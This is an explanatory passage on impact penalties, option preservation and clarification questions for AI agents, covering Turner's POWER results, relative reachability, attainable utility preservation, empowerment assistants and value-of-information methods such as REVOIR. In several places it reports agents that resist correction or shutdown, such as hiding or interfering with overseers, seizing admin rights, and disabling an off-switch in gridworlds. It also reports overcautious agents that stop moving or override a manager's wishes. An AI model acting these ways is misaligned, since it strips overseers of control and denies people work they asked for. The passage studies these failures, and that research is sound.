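If every state has the same average reward, no state is better in itself, so the agent should only preserve its ability to achieve whatever goal it later learns. An Uber driver without a passenger is in roughly this position. If every state has the same POWER, the agent cannot lose any of that ability and should maximise average reward. It should do the same if the announcement will never come, which is why the agent on the shared drive deletes the files when it expects no clarification.

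### A constant chance of learning the goal

The problem becomes much easier if the human has the same probability p of announcing the objective at every step. Let W(s) be the value of being in state s before the announcement. With probability p the human speaks now, and the agent can expect E[V*(s)]. Otherwise it collects the average reward of its current state and moves on to another state s′, where its situation is the same as before:

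W(s) = p E[V*(s)] + (1 − p)(E[R(s)] + γW(s′))

Collecting the terms that depend only on s gives

W(s) = R′(s) + (1 − p)γW(s′), where R′(s) = (1 − p) E[R(s)] + p E[V*(s)]

This is the standard equation for a Markov decision process with reward R′ and discount factor (1 − p)γ. Turner and colleagues prove that the optimal policies for that process are optimal prefix policies. The discount factor is lower than the original γ because the agent may stop following the prefix policy after any step.

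The general problem is a POMDP. POMDPs are PSPACE-hard, which means that researchers know of no efficient method for solving all of them and doubt that one exists. The hidden objective causes no such difficulty in this game. The agent's belief stays at D until the announcement, so it doesn't have to plan for every belief it might come to hold. Because p is constant, the expected remaining wait doesn't depend on how long the agent has already waited. The best action therefore depends only on the current state. The agent can solve an ordinary problem for each possible objective, average the resulting values to get R′, and solve one more ordinary problem. Ordinary problems can still be very large, and Turner and colleagues tested their criterion only in small gridworlds.

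They justify the constant probability by supposing that the designer knows only the average wait before the announcement. The distribution with a constant chance per step assumes less about the timing than any other with that average. If the designer expects to correct the agent after about ten steps, then p, the chance per step, should be 1/10.

In R′, the weight on future ability relative to current reward is p/(1 − p), the odds that the agent learns the objective at a given step. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) concludes that the agent becomes more conservative the later it expects correction, reasoning that this weight grows as p approaches zero. This is a slip, since the weight shrinks as p does. The remark does not appear in the paper he wrote with his colleagues.

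### A hub and two rooms

A small example shows how long an agent should wait, according to the theory. The agent starts in a hub, where it receives a reward of 0.4 per step under either objective. The hub leads to two rooms, and the agent can never leave a room it has entered. In one room, the reward per step is 1 under objective A and 0 under objective B. In the other, these rewards are reversed. The two objectives are equally likely, and the discount factor is 0.9.

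A reward of 1 at every step is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, in total. A room chosen at random is therefore worth 5 on average. Staying in the hub forever is worth 4, so an agent that expects to learn nothing should enter a room at random.

If the human announces the objective while the agent is in the hub, the agent collects 0.4, goes to the right room and earns 1 at every later step. This is worth 0.4 + 0.9 × 10, or 9.4. The hub has a POWER of 1 and each room has a POWER of 0.5, because the agent can reach the right room from the hub under both objectives, but each room is right under only one.

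With a 10% chance of an announcement at each step, R′ in the hub is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 9.4 = 1.30. The discount factor becomes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Waiting in the hub is therefore worth 1.30/(1 − 0.81) = 6.84, compared with 5 for a room.

| Chance of an announcement at each step | Value of waiting in the hub | Value of a room chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.00 | 5 |
| 1% | 4.50 | 5 |
| 2.2% | 5.00 | 5 |
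| 10% | 6.84 | 5 |
| 50% | 8.91 | 5 |

Waiting one more step in the hub is better if the chance p that the human speaks during that step is above 1/45, or about 2.2%. The agent loses 0.1 by waiting, because it earns 0.4 instead of an average of 0.5. If the human speaks, the agent can go to the right room instead of a random one, which adds 0.9 × (10 − 5), or 4.5. The expected gain equals the loss when 4.5p = 0.1.

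The threshold is low because the agent gets nearly as much reward in the hub as it would on average in a room. If the hub gave no reward, waiting would be justified only if the chance of an announcement were at least 1/9 (about 11%) per step. If the hub's reward were above 0.5, the agent should stay there even if it expected never to learn the goal. So if an agent finds useful work in the meantime, waiting can be justified even when clarification is much less likely.

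### How much depends on the assumptions

A constant chance of an announcement at each step favours waiting more than a fixed announcement time with the same average wait, because the announcement may come early, when discounting has hardly reduced its value. At the break-even chance, the agent waits about 45 steps on average. If it knew exactly when the human would speak, it should wait only if that time were at most 16 steps away. An agent told to expect a decision at Friday's meeting should therefore not plan as if the decision might come at any moment.

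The game also assumes that the announcement is truthful. Suppose instead that the human names the right objective only 80% of the time and the agent will hear nothing further. The room she points to is then worth 8 rather than 10, and the chance needed to justify waiting rises from 1/45 to 1/27 (about 3.7%). If she were right only half the time, her announcement would be worthless and the agent should never wait for it.

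Real clarification is rarely complete either. A manager cannot assign a number to every possible state of a shared drive, and is more likely to say "keep the invoices", which settles one question and leaves others unanswered. The theorem assumes that the agent knows the full objective after the announcement, so it overstates the benefit of waiting for a partial message like this. Under that assumption, the agent also has no reason to keep its options open afterwards. In the hub example, it goes straight into the room the human has named and cannot leave if she changes her mind.

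The last important assumption is that the agent cannot influence when the human speaks. It can't ask her for the goal, which would often be the obvious thing to do, and it can't prevent her from speaking. In the game, she announces the goal on schedule even if the agent has spent the whole time gathering resources.

Outside the game, an agent that maximises its own future ability may interfere with the people who are supposed to correct it. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent sharing an environment with people may stop them from correcting it so that it can best pursue its present objective, or may move so far away that they can no longer easily reach it. Turner supports this concern in his thesis by proving that, in a range of environments, most reward functions have optimal policies that keep options open and avoid deactivation.

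Administrator rights on the shared drive and extra copies of every file would help the agent under almost any objective the manager might announce, so they would raise its POWER. They could also make it harder for her to stop the agent or to have a file permanently deleted. The formula doesn't capture this, because it measures what the agent could do for her assuming she can still direct it.

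## How can an agent be built to keep its options open?

An agent can keep its options open without knowing which objectives its principal might have. The prefix policies of the delayed specification game depend on a belief over objectives, which designers can rarely write down. Researchers have therefore looked for substitutes, such as all the states the agent could reach or a set of random goals. An agent that can still do many different things can probably also do what the principal turns out to want.

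The original goal of most of this research was to prevent side effects, which are changes an agent causes that are not part of its stated objective. Side effects usually remove options too. For example, if the box-carrying robot breaks the vase in its path, nobody can put flowers in it.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at every step, which leaves

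r(sₜ, aₜ) − β d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

The first term is the reward for the task. The penalty d measures how much the actual state s differs from a baseline state s′, and β is the weight on that penalty.

An obvious choice for d is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. But this penalty reaches its maximum at the first irreversible action, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the next hundred. Relative reachability instead compares everything the agent could reach from the two states:

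d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σₛ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

R(x; y) is the reachability of state y from state x. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can certainly get there and 0 if it cannot. The measure d is the average loss of reachability over all states, with gains counted as zero.

Suppose the old project files can be on the shared drive, in the archive or gone. The agent can reach all three states while the files are on the drive or in the archive, but only one once they are gone. Archiving therefore has no penalty, and deleting has a penalty of 2/3. If the agent's objective counts only freed space, deleting is worth 10 and archiving 6. The agent archives if β, the weight on the penalty, is above 6, even though it has no belief about whether anybody wants the files.

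Relative reachability still penalizes later losses only slightly. Suppose the drive has ten folders, each either present or gone, which makes 1,024 possible states. Deleting the first folder makes half of those states unreachable, which adds a penalty of 0.5. The second deletion adds 0.25, and the tenth adds about 0.001.

### How a bad baseline causes interference

Krakovna and colleagues tested several baselines in gridworlds, small simulated rooms made of squares. The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as the agent found it. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. Once the person eats it, the agent can no longer restore the starting state, so it is penalized for a change it did not cause. With this baseline and a relative reachability penalty, the agent took the sushi off the belt. On the shared drive, an agent with this baseline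 would have a reason to stop a colleague from deleting her own drafts.

The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline can make the agent undo its own good work. In another gridworld, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase is broken in the baseline, so the agent incurs a penalty for as long as the vase stays whole. With some versions of the penalty, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

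The stepwise inaction baseline is what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalized once for each effect, when it causes it, so it gains nothing by reversing the effect later. To catch delayed effects, the agent has to simulate what would follow if it did nothing more. For example, an agent that puts a vase on a moving belt should be penalized at that point for the breakage that will follow.

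However, doing nothing is not always a sensible default. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent is driving along a winding road. If it did nothing, the car would crash, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats.

### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures the agent's ability to achieve goals rather than reach states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, …, R_N alongside its task reward R. Q_Rᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect under Rᵢ if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

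Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Q_Rᵢ(s, a) − Q_Rᵢ(s, ∅)|

and the agent maximises

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ Penalty(s, a)/Scale(s)

Scale(s) is the sum of the values Q_Rᵢ(s, ∅), which removes the effect of the reward's units. The weight λ plays the same role as β. If there were one auxiliary goal for each of the ten folders, the penalty for the tenth deletion would be at least as large as the penalty for the first.

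The vertical bars make the penalty apply to gains in ability as well as losses, even though a more capable agent could serve the principal better. An agent about to be shut down could achieve more of almost any goal by hiding, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. By penalizing gains, AUP also discourages an agent on the shared drive from acquiring administrator rights it doesn't need.

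Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds with randomly generated auxiliary goals. Only the full version passed every test. A version with the starting-state baseline blocked a pallet on its way to a person, and a version that penalised only losses disabled its off-switch. Even the full version needed to look several steps ahead to pass the off-switch test.

Five random goals were enough to discourage side effects, even though they were unrelated to crates or vases. Turner and colleagues think this works because an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to increase and decrease together.

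### Rewards for future tasks

Another approach is to reward the agent for what it could do next. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, suppose that an unknown second task will follow the current one in the same environment. They add an auxiliary reward:

r_aux(s) = β D(s) Σᵢ F(i) V*ᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability that the next task is i, and V*ᵢ(s) is how well the agent could do that task starting from state s. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. Each possible task is to reach one particular state, and all tasks are equally likely. Turner and colleagues later noted that this is approximately a special case of their result for a constant chance of learning the goal.

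On its own, this reward also encourages interference, since a future task might involve the sushi. Krakovna and colleagues define an auxiliary reward as creating an incentive to interfere if an agent with no task could earn more of that reward by departing from the default policy, which might be to do nothing.

To fix this, they imagine a second agent that has followed the default policy from the start and is now in state s′. In a deterministic environment, the first agent's credit for each future task is the smaller of V*ᵢ(s) and V*ᵢ(s′), so it gets no credit for saving an option that would have disappeared anyway. They prove that this removes the incentive to interfere in deterministic environments, where it gives the same incentives as relative reachability.

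The table shows the average number of interferences or side effects per attempt. In the last column, the agent has to collect two coins without pushing two boxes into places where nobody can move them again.

| Auxiliary reward | Sushi: interference | Vase: side effects | Box: side effects | Coins: side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
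| Future tasks, no default policy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, with default policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

The exact method ran out of memory with three boxes and three coins. The neural network could handle that version but still caused about one side effect per attempt, compared with three for an agent with no auxiliary reward.

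Here the imagined agent does nothing from the start, because the stepwise baseline can fail too. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. After that, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the baseline includes the breakage and the agent gains nothing by closing the door.

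The agent should reverse its own effect in the door example because nobody wanted the draught, but it should leave the vase off the belt because somebody wanted it rescued. A baseline contains no information about what people want, so it cannot always determine whether the agent should reverse an effect.

### Tests of attainable utility preservation

In 2022, Turner and colleagues used their delayed specification game to score AUP in two of the earlier gridworlds. The agent was supposed to reach a goal square without pushing a crate into a corner in the first gridworld or bumping into a person in the second. They calculated how much reward the AUP agent would collect under a given true objective if it learned that objective after ten steps, and compared this with the score of a plain agent that pursued only the goal square.

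AUP did better than the plain agent on 780 of 1,000 random objectives in the crate world, but on only 493 in the other world. Its median advantage was 10.27 in the crate world and −0.03 in the other, where it did no better on a typical objective. Turner and colleagues could not explain the difference.

AUP was ahead by 472 and 495 points when the true objective was to reach the goal without the side effect. When that objective was reversed, to reward the side effect and punish reaching the goal, AUP was behind by only 2 and 20 points. It had kept nearly all its ability to pursue the opposite objective, because an agent that has left the crate alone can still push it into the corner later.

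Two years earlier, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) had run a much larger test in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. They used SafeLife, a game in which cells on a large grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The gridworlds have dozens of states, while SafeLife has billions, and a small disturbance in it can spread unpredictably. The agent earns points for building or clearing patterns. The side-effect score measures damage to green patterns, which the agent's reward ignores.

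The experiments used a single auxiliary goal because learning many random goals would have taken too long. A neural network produced this goal by compressing what the agent saw into one number. The table compares AUP with PPO, the same learning algorithm trained without a penalty.

| Task | Reward compared with PPO | Side effects compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | Higher | 28% |
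| Build patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Clear red cells | About the same | About 75% |

These results show that AUP can work outside toy problems, sometimes without losing reward. They are less informative about unfamiliar environments, because the main comparison tested the agents on the levels they had trained on. Side effects tended to increase with the number of different levels, although AUP still caused fewer than PPO.

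Penalizing any change from the starting state is simpler than AUP and often prevented more damage, but the agent earned less reward. When new cells kept appearing at random, it usually earned none.

### The objection that penalties block useful change

Many useful tasks require irreversible actions, and a penalty on lost options discourages these actions too. Krakovna and colleagues raised this problem in a 2018 paper, using the example of making an omelette. An agent that must never make the starting state unreachable cannot break the eggs, even if a user asks for an omelette.

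They reply that a large enough reward can outweigh a penalty, but not a strict rule. The reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for the eggs, but saving a few seconds by walking through a vase does not outweigh the penalty for breaking it. In the experiments with future tasks, they chose the highest β at which the agent still completed its task. *Conservative Agency* similarly suggests starting with a strict penalty and lowering λ until the agent does something useful.

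This is a good reply if designers can safely test the task beforehand, but otherwise the right penalty weight is hard to guess. In SafeLife, AUP worked well with a final weight (λ) of 0.1, but the agent became more cautious at 0.5 and stopped moving entirely at higher values. Krakovna and colleagues concede that penalising gains makes the problem worse, because the agent then has less reason to improve anything.

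In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapt the AUP penalty to language-model agents by replacing the Q-values with scores from other evaluators and adjusting the penalty's weight during use. These scores don't necessarily measure lost options, so how well the agent preserves its options depends on what the evaluators measure.

A penalty can also outlast the uncertainty that justified it. In the shared drive example, β had to be above 6 for the agent to archive the files. If the manager then confirms that nobody needs them, deleting them adds 3, but the penalty for deletion is more than 4, so the agent leaves them in the archive against her wishes. Designers would have to remove the penalty once the objective is complete, but partial clarifications make it hard to know when that is.

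### Pausing before the irreversible step

*Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* reduces the conflict with useful work by applying the penalty only when the agent chooses its next action. Its measure of impact is the average loss of ability across the agent's belief over objectives:

Impact(s, a) = E_R[max(Q_R(s, ∅) − Q_R(s, a), 0)]

The agent picks the action with the highest value of Q(s, a) − λ Impact(s, a). Q(s, a) is the action's value for the task and leaves out impact penalties on later steps, so a plan that ends in an irreversible action still looks attractive at the beginning.

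The paper's example is a kitchen in which cake and avocado toast both start with dough. Suppose the person is equally likely to want either, the right dish is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and the discount factor is 0.98. Once the dough is ready, baking the cake has an expected reward of 0.5. Its impact is 0.49, because half the time the person wants toast, which the agent could otherwise have made one step later for a discounted reward of 0.98.

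If the penalty is part of the reward, no value of λ makes the agent prepare the dough and then wait. Finishing a dish is worth 0.5 − 0.49λ. When λ is below about 1.02, this is positive, so the agent makes the dough and immediately guesses which dish to bake. When λ is higher, the agent has no reason to make dough.

If the penalty applies only to the choice of action, the agent makes the dough, because this rules out neither dish. It then compares baking, which scores 0.5 − 0.49λ, with waiting one step, which scores 0.49. It waits if λ is above about 0.02.

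In the paper's experiments, some agents behaved this way, though they occasionally did nothing instead of making dough. The result also depended on what the agent believed the person might want. An agent that thought the person might want pasta left the flour alone, because pasta uses flour directly.

The rule doesn't account for when clarification will arrive, so if the person never answers and there is no deadline, the agent will wait beside the dough forever. It also ignores gains in ability, so it would not discourage an agent from disabling its off-switch.

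### Making actions reversible

Developers can also change the environment so that fewer actions are irreversible. A sandbox is an isolated copy of a system where an agent can try an action without affecting the original. A checkpoint is a saved state that someone can restore, and an undo function reverses a single action. The agent on the shared drive could save the project files to a separate system before deleting them.

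Suppose having to restore the files is worth −2, compared with −50 for losing them. With a reliable backup, deleting at 95% confidence is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 2 = 9.4. Archiving is worth 8.85, so the agent no longer has a reason to avoid deleting. If restoring might fail, deleting is still the better choice as long as the backup works at least 77% of the time.

That calculation assumes that somebody notices the loss before the backup expires. Some effects also can't be reversed from a backup. If the agent sends an email, restoring the mailbox does not change what the recipient has read. Restoring a whole drive can cause the same kind of interference as a bad baseline, because it erases colleagues' changes since the checkpoint. Backing up only the affected files avoids most of that damage.

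### Preserving the person's options

An agent that keeps its own options open may leave the person with fewer. Empowerment methods are designed to preserve the person's options instead. Empowerment measures how much someone's actions can affect what happens next. In simple cases, it is the logarithm of the number of states the person could bring about.

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) adds the person's empowerment to the agent's reward. The researchers tested this in a gridworld where heavy blocks trap a simulated person who wants to reach a particular square. The agent can move the blocks but doesn't know which square it is. The table shows how often the person reached the square.

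| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates | 100% | 100% |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% | 55% |
| Infers the goal from every square | 90% | 50% |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 100% |

The assistants that inferred the goal sometimes put a block on the square the person wanted. The person then stood next to it and gave no further clues. But when the list of candidate goals was short and correct, inferring the goal was faster. Starting from the centre, the person needed 2.6 steps on average with an assistant that inferred the goal, compared with 4.8 with the empowerment assistant.

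Du and colleagues also asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft with help from an AI copilot. Rewarding the copilot for a rough estimate of empowerment raised successful landings from 17% to 33%. When they gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, since a craft in the air can reach more places than one on the ground.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses a version that is easier to estimate in complicated environments. It measures how much the person's actual choices affect later states, rather than the most they could affect them:

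Σₜ γᵗ I(aₜᴴ; s⁺ | sₜ)

I is mutual information, or how much the person's current action aₜᴴ reveals about a later state s⁺. The paper proves that, over a long enough horizon, a high value of I guarantees the person a certain average reward. The proof assumes that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states and that the person could eventually reach any state.

In the cooking game Overcooked, the method scored 72.0, 8.4 and 91.3 in three kitchens. An assistant that inferred the person's reward scored 60.3, 6.0 and 39.2, and one that acted at random scored 59.4, 6.0 and 69.3. The partner was a simulated person, so these results don't show how well the method would work with real people.

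People also sometimes want to give up options. The same paper points out that having a child limits a couple's freedom to travel, and that an assistant should not discourage them for that reason. It adds that developers must decide whose empowerment counts. On the shared drive, keeping the project files gives a colleague more options, but the manager may want them permanently deleted.

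## When should the agent ask instead of acting?

An agent should ask a question when it expects the answer to improve its decision enough to outweigh the burden of asking. The agent could send the manager one message to find out whether anybody still wants the old project files on the shared drive. But each question takes some of her time, and an agent that asks about everything saves her little work.

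### The value of information

Decision theorists call the expected improvement the value of information. The idea goes back to *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer, and to Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966). Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language-model agents. Let b be the agent's belief over objectives, and let U(θ, a) be how good action a is if the objective is θ. An agent that acts now can expect

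V(b) = maxₐ Σ_θ b(θ) U(θ, a)

If it first asks question q, each possible answer y would change its belief to b_y, and it would then choose the best action for that new belief. The value of the question is

VoI(q) = Σ_y p(y | q) V(b_y) − V(b)

where p(y | q) is the probability of answer y. The agent should ask the most valuable question if its value exceeds its cost, and otherwise act.

Suppose the manager will answer correctly and immediately. There is a 95% chance she will say nobody wants the files, and the agent will then delete them, which is worth 10. Otherwise it will archive them, which is worth 6. Asking first therefore has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 6 = 9.8, before subtracting the penalty for asking.

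How much the agent gains by asking depends on what it would otherwise do. If no clarification will come later, its best alternative is to delete the files now, which is worth 7, so asking adds 2.8. If the manager will clarify the goal later anyway, the agent can archive the files and wait, which is worth 8.85, so asking adds only 0.95.

An agent that expects corrections should therefore be less willing to ask a question now. Suppose interrupting the manager lowers the payoff by 2. The agent should ask if it will hear nothing more from her, but archive and wait if it will hear more later. If there is a 50% chance that she raises the matter herself, archiving is worth about 7.4 and the question is worth about 2.4, which is more than the 2 lost by interrupting her, so the agent should still ask. An answer is also worth less once the agent has done work that the answer might have changed.

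The formula also covers weaker evidence, such as the access log. Suppose the log has a 50% chance of showing a recent entry if somebody wants the files and a 5% chance if nobody does. If the agent finds an entry, it should archive the files. If it finds none, it becomes 97% sure that they are unwanted and should delete them. If no clarification comes later, checking the log first is worth 8.21 on average, 1.21 more than deleting at once. After the check, the manager's answer is worth 2.6 if there is an entry and 1.5 if there isn't. If asking lowers the payoff by 2, the agent should ask only when it finds an entry.

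### Why low confidence is a poor reason to ask

A common rule is to ask whenever confidence falls below a threshold. The table shows why this can go wrong on the shared drive.

| Probability that nobody wants the files | Value of asking, no later clarification | Value of asking, later clarification expected |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 3.20 | 0.80 |
| 93.3% | 3.73 | 0.93 |
| 95% | 2.80 | 0.95 |
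| 99% | 0.56 | 0.56 |

If no clarification will come later, asking is worth more at 95% confidence than at 50%. An agent that is 50% sure that deleting the files is right will archive them anyway, which loses at most 4. An agent that is 95% sure will delete them, and if it is wrong, it does 56 worse than if it had archived them. Asking is most valuable at 93.3% confidence, where deleting and archiving are equally good. If asking reduces the payoff by 2.5, an agent that asks whenever its confidence is below 90% will ask unnecessarily at 50% and fail to ask when it should at 95%.

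Dong and colleagues tested the value-of-information rule on guessing games with different stakes. Identifying the right animal out of 100 earned 1 point, while diagnosing the right disease out of 15 earned 10. Each question carried the same penalty in both games. In the medical game, their agent kept asking for several rounds after a confidence threshold would have stopped it. The table gives its scores with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The alternatives include confidence thresholds and fixed numbers of questions, which the researchers tuned for each penalty.

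| Cost per question | Value-of-information rule | Best tuned alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

Without any tuning, the rule did better when the penalty for each question was low, but it asked too much when the penalty was high. At the highest penalty, it scored worse than the score of about 0 it would have got by asking nothing. An agent with accurate probabilities would not, on average, do worse than if it asked nothing, so the model probably overestimated the value of the answers. Dong and colleagues found that the model's probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals.

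### Information gain

Information gain measures how much an answer is likely to reduce the agent's uncertainty, regardless of how the agent uses the answer. It is the expected fall in entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A yes-or-no question yields one bit if the agent considers both answers equally likely, and less if it considers one more likely.

The agent on the shared drive could ask the manager whether she would rather give the freed space to the sales team or the design team. If the agent considers both equally likely, her answer gives it 1 bit of information. Asking whether anybody wants the old files gives it 0.29 bits on average, because it is already 95% sure of the answer. But if somebody else allocates the space, the answer to the first question doesn't affect what the agent should do, so it has no value.

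*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that collects food for a person and can ask her to rate each item. The robot has time for only four moves, and either of two routes could be best. Both routes include the cherry and neither includes the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. The paper's method finds the two plausible plans whose difference in value is most uncertain, then picks the question that reveals most about that difference. It still maximizes information gain, but about which plan is better rather than about everything the person likes.

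A fact that matters a great deal to the principal may not be worth asking about if it wouldn't change what the agent does. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that plans the most profitable blend of sweets from outdated prices. If it has the old price of glucose syrup, it will expect a profit of $3,250 when the best possible is $2,800, but it will still choose the right blend, so asking for the new price would not help. Asking for the new price of maltose would help, because that price changes which blend is best.

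Tang and colleagues measure a fact's importance by the worst-case loss of the safest plan when the agent doesn't know that fact, which requires no probabilities. On the shared drive without later clarification, the safest plan is to archive the files, which loses at most 4 whether the agent is 50% or 95% sure. Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) also plan for the worst case in *Game of Thought*. Their agent chooses questions as if an opponent had picked the hidden item to make it hard to find, and this improved its worst results in every setting they tested. Such caution makes sense when the agent's probabilities are unreliable or delay is dangerous, as in medical diagnosis. For the manager's agent, it would mean ignoring good evidence that the files are unwanted.

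### How REVOIR decides

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, turn the calculation into a procedure for language models, REVOIR, which needs no training. They model the conversation as an assistance game whose reward is how well the result fits the user's intent, minus the cost of reading and writing messages. In their question-answering experiments, the procedure worked as follows:

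1. A language model proposes five guesses about the user's intent and scores how well each fits the conversation. The rescaled scores serve as the agent's belief over objectives.
2. The model drafts a response and scores it under each guess. The weighted average is the expected reward of acting now.
3. If the user can correct the response, the model simulates a correction under each guess and estimates how good its next attempt would be. This adds to the value of acting.
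4. The model drafts five questions. For each one, it simulates the user's answer under each guess, updates its belief, and estimates the value of acting afterwards. It then subtracts the cost of the question and the answer.
5. The agent asks the best question if asking is worth more than acting. Otherwise it acts. After each reply, it starts again.

The value of acting in the third step is approximately

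V_act = R + (1 − w_max) Σₙ wₙ(Rₙ − Cₙ)

R is the expected reward of the first response. For guess n, wₙ is its weight, Rₙ is the expected reward after the simulated correction, and Cₙ is the burden of that correction on the user. The agent assumes that the chance of a correction is 1 − w_max, where w_max is the largest weight, so an agent that is 95% sure of one guess assumes a 5% chance. If the first response is final, the second term disappears. As with the shared drive, the prospect of later clarification makes a question less valuable.

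Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also show that choosing questions by information gain is a special case of their rule. If the reward depends only on the probability the agent assigns to the true intent, and messages carry no penalty, the most valuable question is the one with the highest information gain. They compared their rule with a version of this method.

### How well REVOIR works

One test used ADAPT, a text simulation of a kitchen with more than 230 objects. The agent has to cook a meal, such as an omelette, for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of these preferences. A model that other researchers had fine-tuned to ask questions on this task satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions.

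REVOIR reached those scores with example users in its prompt. Without them it scored about 50%, so roughly half of its lead came from the examples rather than from its rule for asking. Even without the examples, it did about as well as an agent that always asked, with one eleventh of the questions. REVOIR also had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the other agents could ask at any point.

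The second test used ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has several film versions. A language model played the user, and another scored the final answers from 0 to 1. In one version, the agent's first answer was final, while in the other the user could reject it and explain what they had meant. The table gives averages per conversation with the small model Llama 3.1 8B. Messages within the word budget count as no burden on the user, so a larger budget makes questions less of a burden. ReAct is a standard prompting method in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting.

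| Method | Questions, first answer final | Score | Questions, user can correct | Corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, smallest budget | 1.94 | 0.537 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, largest budget | 5.57 | 0.553 | 2.58 | 1.27 | 0.562 |
| Information gain, smallest budget | 1.96 | 0.526 | 2.24 | 1.39 | 0.560 |
| Information gain, largest budget | 9.06 | 0.536 | 8.53 | 1.67 | 0.556 |
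| ReAct | 3.80 | 0.541 | 4.45 | 0.64 | 0.568 |

When the user could correct it, REVOIR asked about half as many questions. The combined number of questions and corrections also fell at every budget except the smallest, where it rose from 1.94 to 2.24. Scores differed much less than the number of questions did, so the main benefit with this model was fewer interruptions.

More reasoning did not produce the same judgement. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5.4-mini under ReAct, it asked fewer questions, and its answers improved only slightly and inconsistently. Other reasoning models behaved similarly. The researchers think the models used the extra effort to try to write better answers rather than to check whether they had understood the question.

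Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored higher when it answered directly than with any method that asked questions, because its direct answers listed the actors from several versions of the film and so covered most readings of the question. The scoring did not penalise long answers. Listing several answers works when the user can skim for the relevant one, but the agent on the shared drive cannot both keep the files and permanently delete them.

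### What one-step planning and simulated users leave out

REVOIR assumes it will act right after the next answer, so it can overlook a question that is useful only in combination with others. Tang and colleagues describe an agent that plans shared rides for two vehicles without knowing that no ride may last more than 25 minutes. This rule doesn't affect the best plan while the agent knows only the official records. Once the agent has learned every other missing fact, such as that one vehicle must be back by 10:00, not knowing the rule could make its plan 14% worse. An agent that looks one question ahead would at first see no reason to ask about ride times, and it might see one later only if other questions had seemed worth asking.

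REVOIR also cannot fully mix questions with partial work, so it cannot calculate the value of a plan such as making Alice's pie crust before asking about the filling.

The simulated users may make corrections look more reliable than they are. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked people to read some of the conversations and judge the answers as if they were the user. These readers accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user had rejected. Six of those 10 sounded satisfactory but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. Real users might have let these mistakes pass.

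Tang and colleagues found a related problem when 19 people answered a planning agent's questions and reviewed its plans. After a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated user. An agent that relies on corrections, as REVOIR does when it can, may therefore ask too few questions.

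### Teaching models to ask

Research on clarification questions began with ranking them. For *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, Rao and Daumé (2018) collected about 77,000 posts from technical help forums, each with another user's clarifying question and the reply. Someone asking for help with Ubuntu, for example, might forget to say which version they have. Asking for the version is useful, but asking for the make of their wifi card probably isn't. Asking whether they have a particular version is too narrow, because a "no" would reveal little.

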